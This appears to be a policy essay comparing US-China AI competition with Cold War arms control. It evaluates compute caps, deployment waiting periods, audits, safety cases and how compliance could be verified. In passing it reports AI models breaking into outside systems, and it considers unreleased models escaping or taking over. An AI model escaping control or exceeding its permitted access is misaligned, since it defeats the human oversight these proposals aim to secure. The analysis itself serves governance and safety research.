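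Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying for the race story to the technology industry. They draw on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues about technology companies as power brokers between the two countries. In a separate chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues accept that some of those actors believe it. They compare the pattern to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat, and the missile gap fits that description well.

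But a claim can still be true when the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. The Soviet Union was building missiles, though far fewer than the Air Force feared. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China's public restraint is also weak evidence that it has no secret program, since Washington said nothing publicly about an atomic bomb in 1942.

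Chinese commentators as well as Americans describe a contest over AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to Washington's fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. But the two governments could compete for partners and markets for years without either trying to build superintelligence first.

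Amodei takes the opposing view. In his November essay he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks safety agreements with China. His argument doesn't require China to be racing now, because a capable follower could start to race as soon as the leader slowed down, and a government can change its intentions faster than a rival can rebuild a lead. The weakness is that nothing China does could count as evidence against his argument, which China could apply to the United States just as easily.

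At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position fits a government that fears the technology, but also one that is behind and would gain if the leading country slowed down.

China appears to be behind. Its best public models trail the leading American ones by some months, but the most advanced American models are not public, and outsiders know little about what Chinese laboratories have held back. Measuring a lead is also harder than it was in 1961, because satellite photographs of a data center don't show what runs inside it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that an algorithm's full range of abilities is hard to discover even for someone who has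 the algorithm.

On this evidence, the two countries' companies are racing each other commercially, but at the government level, the United States seems to be doing most of the racing toward superintelligence. We can be moderately confident in the second judgment, since it depends largely on the absence of visible signs that the other government is racing.

### What a hotline can reveal

Direct communication can correct some mistakes about a rival. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages home by handing them to a telegraph company's runner. According to Lawfare, this experience led the two governments to set up a hotline in 1963. It was a teleprinter link, so both sides had time to translate and think. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward a damaged American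 ship, the *Liberty*, only to investigate.

The *Liberty* message worked because the Soviets could already see the aircraft and needed only an explanation. A hotline is much less useful for activities that the other side cannot see. The US-Soviet hotline opened during the Cold War arms race, but it gave neither side a count of the other's missiles. A government that wanted to hide a program could also lie over a hotline.

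The United States and China agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998 and a defense link in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. But these links don't guarantee that the other side will answer, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).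 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said only that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

The case for the channel is strongest when a government might mistake an accident for an attack. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected government could have minutes to judge whether the other was responsible. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommendations written before the agreement, adds the case of a frontier model stolen by a group that belongs to neither state. It argues that the older links lack the speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience to handle such cases.

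The channel cannot show whether China is racing, or how far ahead the United States is. Evidence about the size of a program has to come from intelligence or from inspection, which needs a separate agreement. The channel may be least useful for the most alarming incidents. A government that reports what its escaped model did also reveals what its models can do, and the rival may learn that the race is closer than it thought. Each side therefore has a reason to report late or vaguely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Regular contact would at least show each side how the other normally behaves, which would make an unusual silence easier to notice.

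### Signs of an imagined, one-sided or real race

A race is probably imaginary if estimates of the rival's program are based on what the rival could build rather than what it is building, and come mainly from people who benefit when the threat looks larger. Another warning sign is that analysts treat each failure to find the program as proof that the rival has hidden it well. The right response is to search more widely, and to decide beforehand how many failed searches would change the estimate.

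In a one-sided race, one side learns from good evidence that its rival is doing little, but finds new reasons to continue. This happened at Los Alamos in the winter of 1944. Observers can test for it by asking, before the evidence arrives, what finding would lead the program to slow down. If nobody can name one, the rival is no longer the reason for the race.

A real race leaves traces even when both sides try to hide it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing work on fission in journals. He concluded that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. A racing rival also moves scarce people and materials away from other uses, and changes its pace when its competitor does. In China's case, the signs would be leading laboratories that suddenly stop publishing their models and research, and a government that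 takes computing power away from commercial customers for a single project.

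## Choosing what to limit

Rivals who agree to slow a race have to write down what each will stop doing. They rarely agree on where the danger begins, so they limit something that stands in for it, such as missile launchers or computing power. A good limit meets three conditions. It restricts something that helps a developer win, rivals can see whether a developer respects it, and a developer that reaches it can't easily shift its effort to something the limit doesn't cover. The main Cold War treaties met these conditions unevenly.

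### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 175 nuclear tests, more than in any other year. Many were in the atmosphere and spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found it in milk and children's teeth. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

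The ban was easy to check, since an atmospheric test releases debris that instruments can detect from far away. But weapon designers moved their work underground. The two superpowers had set off about 550 nuclear devices before the treaty, roughly 30 a year. They set off about 1,200 more by 1992, roughly 40 a year, all underground. American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground program a condition of supporting the treaty, and those tests helped produce the small warheads that later missiles carried in groups.

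The treaty restricted weapons designers a little. The largest Soviet atmospheric test had yielded about 50 megatons, while the largest underground test ever yielded about 5. But its main achievement was to remove most of the fallout, which harmed both sides and which neither needed in order to compete. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure but did not stop the arms race.

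### Counting launchers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One of the two agreements roughly froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years. Launchers were a natural thing to limit because each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, though not the warheads on each missile. The agreement did not stop either side from deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which the United States had begun to do in 1970.

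| | 1972 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,670 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,350 | 2,340 |
| American strategic warheads | 5,700 | 10,600 |
| Soviet strategic warheads | 2,500 | 10,300 |

These figures are rounded. The 1972 count of Soviet launchers includes some still under construction, and the warhead counts include those on bombers. The counting rules changed a little between the two dates, but not enough to explain a rise from about 8,000 warheads to more than 20,000.

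Extra warheads also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, so striking first leaves it worse off. With ten warheads on each missile, a single missile can destroy five. Adding warheads could therefore give two sides with equal numbers of launchers more to fear from each other.

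The negotiators knew that the limits did not cover multiple warheads. In 1970 the United States had proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with inspections on Soviet soil that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that allowed testing, which would have let it catch up. The United States led in the technology and did not want to give up its lead. Henry Kissinger, who led the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of missiles with multiple warheads would mean.

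The freeze had some value. The Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 land-based missiles a year in the late 1960s, and that growth stopped. But adding launchers was only one way to increase the number of targets a country could hit.

### Limiting defenses

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited weapons that shoot down missiles. It allowed each side two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the number of sites to one. Limiting defenses can make sense even though they kill nobody, because a defense gives the other side a reason to build more missiles.

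Suppose a country thinks it can deter an attack if 200 of its warheads would get through, and each enemy interceptor stops one warhead. It needs 300 warheads against 100 interceptors. If it thinks the enemy might have 1,000 interceptors by the time its own new missiles are ready, it will start building toward 1,200 warheads. The treaty removed the reason to prepare for the larger number of interceptors.

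The treaty met the three conditions better than the launcher freeze did. A nationwide defense would have weakened the other side's deterrent, and it needed huge radars that took years to build and could not be hidden. American satellites found one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. Neither side had a good substitute for interceptors.

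The treaty still came too late to stop the deployment of multiple warheads. The United States had developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet defenses, but it kept deploying them after the treaty capped those defenses. By then there were other reasons to continue, such as the larger number of targets the warheads could cover, just as there had been for the atomic bomb project after Germany dropped out.

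President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, saying that the United States needed protection from states such as North Korea. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past American defenses and blamed the withdrawal for them. By then the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the treaty had allowed at a single site, although their locations would have violated it.

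This sequence fits the theory that defenses provoke new weapons but doesn't prove it. The number of deployed American and Russian warheads kept falling for more than a decade after the withdrawal, and Russia may have wanted some of the new weapons anyway.

### How limits age

Negotiators write limits to fit the race as it stands at the time. Later, technology may open a way around a limit, a country outside the agreement may join the race, or a party may come to want what it gave up. The United States gave up little under the ABM Treaty in 1972, when missile defenses worked badly. By 2001 it saw a new threat and had better technology to meet it, so staying in the treaty meant giving up far more.

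New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, avoided the main mistake of SALT I by limiting warheads as well as launchers. Each side could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. But the treaty did not cover shorter-range weapons, of which Russia had many more, or some of the new weapons Putin announced in 2018. It also did not cover China, whose arsenal grew from about 240 warheads to about 600 while the treaty was in force. That growth made limits on only the United States and Russia less attractive to Washington.

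Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for a new and better one instead of an extension. Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did. This is still a form of arms control, but either government can end it overnight, and it lacks the treaty's inspections.

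Limits on AI will probably become outdated faster than limits on nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to revise its limits without a new treaty each time.

### Treaties that ask little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states obey most of the treaties they sign because those treaties mostly require little more than the states would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who took the high rate of compliance as a sign that agreements work without much enforcement. They defined a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger gains, but it also makes cheating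 more profitable, so it needs heavier penalties.

If a lab plans to spend 50 percent of its computing power on making its AI more capable, it could comply with a 60 percent cap without changing its plans. A 15 percent cap would slow the lab down, but it would also give the lab a strong reason to cheat.

Much of the record supports Downs and colleagues. The United States had no plans for more missile launchers in 1972, so the freeze required almost no change from it. The ABM Treaty required a larger change, since the Nixon administration had proposed a dozen defended sites, but that plan had survived the Senate in 1969 by a single vote. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required a great deal of its members but provided no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a large biological weapons program after joining it.

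Rivals can sometimes accept both deep limits and enforcement. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, many of them nearly new, while inspectors from the other side watched. This supports the claim that deep limits need enforcement. Shallow limits can be useful too. The test ban removed fallout, although weapons designers lost little by it. A limit on something nobody yet wants may also constrain rivals later, as the ABM Treaty did for about two decades before the United States withdrew.

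A limit's success is therefore better measured by how much developers depart from the plans they had before accepting it than by whether they comply. Anyone judging a proposed limit on AI should get those plans, or at least current spending figures, before negotiations start, because a developer that expects a cap has a reason to inflate both.

### Auditing safety

The White House accord of September 2026 is a shallow agreement in this sense. It asks companies for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It also asks them to make sure that their models don't break into outside systems, a clause Mascellino connects to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. Like fallout, such break-ins are a visible harm, and companies can compete without causing them.

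TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of penalties in the pact. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore hire a lenient evaluator, or satisfy a strict one on paper without changing its practices.

Rivals can agree on audits quickly because no company falls behind by accepting them. Audits may also catch failures that a company's own staff have missed or have reasons to ignore. And they give outsiders initial access to the companies, which any stricter limit would need.

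Even with good audits, the labs would still compete for the same prize. Gan estimates what would happen if audits raised the share of computing power that all three racing labs spend on safety research from 5 to 25 percent. The labs would respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1 percent.

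The labs speed up because, when development is safer, each extra month of delay prevents less danger but still reduces a lab's chance at the prize by as much as before. The same thing happens to a lesser degree if audits make safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

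The model probably exaggerates this response. Its labs earn nothing from customers, so those that put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research serve no customers, which no real company could afford. Still, the reduction to 53.6 percent is close to the 47 percent that a common rule would achieve if limited to a year's delay. The common rule needs a longer delay to reach 4.1 percent. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan models a single lab under a regulator, with no rivals. In that model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent without delaying AI.

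A required safety share could therefore do considerable good, but the accord doesn't contain one. It calls for checks on whatever safety work the companies choose to do.

### Capping research computing

A cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable would directly limit how fast AI advances. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. Their proposal would move much of the research share to customers and safety work, and independent auditors would verify published figures on how each company uses its chips. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that could follow once AI does AI research, by about a year. They doubt a year would be enough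 to prevent an AI takeover, but see it as time to negotiate something more durable.

A cap on computing power for research has commercial appeal, because companies can sell the computing power they no longer use for research to customers. According to *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might make such a shift anyway. Leicht considers limits on inputs easy to measure and agree to, but also fairly easy to game.

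The effect on speed is smaller than the cut in computing power. In Gan's model, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent extends the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22. Total computing power keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a larger effect. In its simple model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. But the model assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress by improving its own software without more chips.

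That assumption matters because better software could undermine a computing cap, as multiple warheads undermined the launcher freeze. Chips, like launchers, are large and countable. Researchers who could no longer get more chips would have a strong incentive to make more progress with each one, and AI models could help them.

A cap on a share also loosens as companies buy more chips. If total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 percent of it will equal the original 64 percent after about a year. A cap set at a fixed amount would stay strict for longer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests capping spending on research computing at zero, or at 10 percent of the end-of-2026 level of all computing spending. Companies could still gain from better software under a fixed cap, so it too would need to be lowered over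 time.

Companies could also evade a cap by doing research on outside computers that nobody audits, or by labeling capability research as something else. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, the error would still matter under a cap of 15 percent.

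The line between safety and capability research is especially easy to blur, because much work serves both. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid drawing it. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, and would have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety share. If a company disguised capability research as safety research, its rivals could then use almost all of it.

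### Making new models wait

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. They could still sell the model during that time, so they would lose little revenue. The rule would slow the process Amodei considers most dangerous, in which each model helps build the next one faster than people can follow. It would also give companies time to find a model's faults before the model can pass them on.

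Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay progress if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar result for superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

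The two estimates agree partly because they come from the same forecasting model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on the model's details, and both estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing could buy. (Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version by itself as an experiment.)

Companies could shorten the wait in practice by releasing many small improvements and claiming that none was significantly more capable than the last. They could also use a new model's output to train an older one that has already completed the wait. A rule covering every change to a model and everything the model produces would close both loopholes, but someone would have to trace how each model had been used.

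A longer wait would do more. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, and Westover suggested six months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates computing caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and calls combining the two ideal. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research.

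A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would do this from April 2027. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and bar them for a set period from using a new model in that research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that it could slow AI development meaningfully, though they had advised one of the bill's sponsors.

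### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Under a rule based on safety cases, a company may proceed only if independent assessors find its argument convincing. This is the only one of the four options that limits the danger itself. It would let a company with a safe method go fast, and it would reward companies for choosing safer designs, even much less efficient ones. Lifland and colleagues think the best system in principle would combine safety cases with a legal ceiling on the risk each company may create. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, such a system lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent, but that estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation.

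A monthly ceiling on each company's risk can still allow a high total risk. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk a month for each company. Over 18 months, one company could then create a total risk of about 17 percent, and three companies about 42 percent. The allowance also renews each month, however much risk a company has already created. A ceiling on the industry's total risk would avoid this, but the companies would have to agree on how to divide it.

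The greater difficulty is that nobody can yet measure such risks reliably. Westover argues that there is no known way to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. A company could win their approval by writing a persuasive argument instead of building a safer model.

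A company can also get around a rule that applies only when it releases a model by keeping its most capable model internal. That model can still speed up research and may still be stolen, while the public knows less about what AI can do. A rule that stops a company only when danger is close may stop it too late. Westover compares this to waiting until the edge of a cliff to brake, without knowing how well the brakes work. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had the same trouble with a threshold they could not locate, even without the pressure of having a product to sell.

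Computing caps and waiting periods are cruder, but they don't require anyone to know the point at which danger rises sharply. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with simple rules, including a temporary pause if necessary, and introduce risk ceilings as assessors improve. Leicht also wants to proceed in stages, first limiting inputs, then setting safety standards, and finally limiting the rate of progress.

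A cap and a waiting period are both easy to break on chips that nobody is watching, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Even a rule that doesn't mention computing power, such as a ban on using a new model for research, depends on knowing what all of a company's computers are doing.

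## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

A company can prove it is keeping to a computing cap only by letting someone see how it uses its chips. A rival or a thief could use the same access to learn how the company trains its models or where to find those models. Governments had this problem with missiles and nuclear tests, because an inspector who could find a hidden weapon could also learn how to attack the base around it.

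### How much inspectors may see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues in five steps that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

1. Weapons are expensive. Two rivals could save money by agreeing on the terms that an arms race would lead to anyway, and skipping the race.
2. Each may fear that the other will cheat in secret. But a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like, so fear of cheating doesn't explain by itself why agreements are rare.
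3. Inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating. They may also see how well it guards its bases, how good its permitted weapons are, or how few it has.
4. Monitoring therefore has a lower and an upper limit. With too little, cheating pays. With too much, the inspecting side learns enough to do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.
5. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, no agreement can satisfy both sides. If satellites and spies already provide enough information, the rivals can agree without inspectors.

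If inspections could reveal cheating without revealing anything else, rivals in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would do no better than in an open arms race, and both sides would save the cost of the race by complying.

A treaty needs more inspection if a cheater could succeed quickly, gain a great deal or pass the work off as civilian. States can tolerate less inspection if the banned activity takes place in buildings that hold other secrets. A ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs requires inspectors at a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons would require them at many military bases.

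Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, nearly always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites of the security office that both guarded him and hid the weapons programs. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the war, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because some American leaders also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

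Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. A weak state may have more to hide from inspectors than a strong one. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it if it learned of the shortage.

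### Three inspections or twenty

Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted about missiles he did not have, was in a similar position during the test ban talks. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But a seismic signal alone might not show whether a bomb or an earthquake had caused it. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained events, and the two governments spent years arguing over how many visits to allow.

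| Date | American position on yearly inspections | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 | 2 or 3, but in doubt |
| July 1963 | Leave out underground tests | None |

Most of these figures come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* and Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). According to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the April offer was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years.

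A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept an American offer of two to four inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets thought the negotiator Arthur Dean had made this offer in two informal conversations without an interpreter. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unexplained events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors chose events at random, 20 visits would give them a 90 percent chance of reaching at least one test site. Seven visits would give them a 53 percent chance, and three a 27 percent chance. Inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious events, though a visit might not always produce proof.

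Even seven visits would have only a 7 percent chance of catching a single secret test. The right quota therefore depended on how many illegal tests it would take to matter. Some senior American officials accepted an imperfect system because it would discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. He had some reason to think so, since Burr and Montford report that American officials also saw inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also objected because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The negotiators finally left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

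### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, rivals should not have agreed to such a ban. The United States probably signed because it had already renounced these weapons and thought they had little military use, so it expected to lose little if the Soviets cheated.

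The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products but secretly worked on weapons. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but the photographs couldn't reliably show whether a factory made vaccines or weapons, because both require much of the same equipment.

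In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

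It therefore took more than a decade to settle the cause of a leak that had killed dozens of people. Defections can expose a hidden program, but nobody can plan when they will happen. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989, and the inspectors in Iraq owed some of their main discoveries to the defection of Saddam's son-in-law.

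Later attempts to add inspections ran into the same trade-off. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years without reaching Russia's military laboratories. In their history of the Soviet program, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that the United States passed up a chance for inspections in the 1990s mainly to keep its biodefense work secret. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspections would expose defense secrets and companies' confidential information without catching determined cheats.

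### Inspecting a missile without learning its design

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Many of them traveled on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite, so the ban needed inspectors on the ground. American negotiators at first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. They later realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories, and the final treaty relied on narrower checks.

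- **Declarations:** Each side listed its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the sites to confirm the numbers.
- **Destruction:** Inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles. By June 1991 the United States had eliminated 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846.
- **Short-notice visits:** Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors could choose among the declared sites but could not go anywhere they liked.
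- **Factory gates:** Inspectors lived beside one plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what came out.

The Votkinsk plant made a permitted long-range missile that shared features with a banned one. The Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of check reduced the risk to secrets enough for both sides to accept it.

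Politics also affected how leaders judged the risk of inspections. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections seemed less dangerous to Mikhail Gorbachev's government than to its military. This weakens Coe and Vaynman's evidence somewhat, because leaders who want an agreement may convince themselves that the risk to their secrets is small.

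The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and American officials based their case largely on secret intelligence. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display, but the United States did not attend and said a display could not prove how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty that August. Continued inspections might not have saved the treaty, since American officials also wanted to match China's missiles, which it did not limit.

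### When cheating pays

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheater if they make its expected payoff lower than that of complying. Suppose a developer gets a payoff of 10 by keeping an agreement. If it cheats, each month of cheating adds a month to its lead. It gets 16 if that lead becomes decisive before its rival can respond, and 4 if the rival responds in time and the agreement collapses into a race. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of a timely response is below (16 − 10)/(16 − 4), or 50 percent.

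| Chance of discovery each month | Time the rival needs to restart | Decisive lead | Chance of a response in time | Cheater's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 6 months | 34% | 11.9 |
| 10% | None | 6 months | 47% | 10.4 |
| 20% | 2 months | 6 months | 59% | 8.9 |
| 10% | 2 months | 12 months | 65% | 8.2 |

In the top row, only a discovery in the first four months comes in time, because the rival needs the last two months to restart. Cheating is worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the others. If a decisive lead were worth 40 instead of 16, the chance of a timely response needed to deter cheating would rise from 50 to 83 percent.

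A developer can also gain a lead by keeping its best models internal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm that breaks a pact normally gains nothing, because its rival sees the breach and responds at once. But if rivals see each advance only after a fixed lag, a firm can go at full speed for the whole lag while its rival keeps pace with safety research. The rival can speed up once it learns of the breach, but it never closes the gap, because it can't go faster than full speed.

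Take the earlier example, in which safety research moves at half of full speed. The lag makes no difference if the hazard from racing is below 5 percent a year, when the firms always race, or above 10 percent, when they can always pace. In between, the lag decides. If the hazard is constant and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

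| Hazard from racing, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |

If every yearly rate in the example were ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, so a fast-moving industry needs much quicker disclosure. In the model, a hidden system creates no danger until the firm releases it. That assumption is too hopeful for AI, since an unreleased system could escape or cause damage.

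### Why a verified pause gets harder to keep

Developers keep buying chips during a pause, and those chips would help a country that decided to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two countries could sustain a verified pause under these conditions. In its example, one country is six months behind the other. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, which becomes harder as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

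During the pause neither country's AI improves, but computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. The other country then has less time to discover it and respond, so inspections have to find cheating at a higher rate.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed to deter it, per month |
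|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% |

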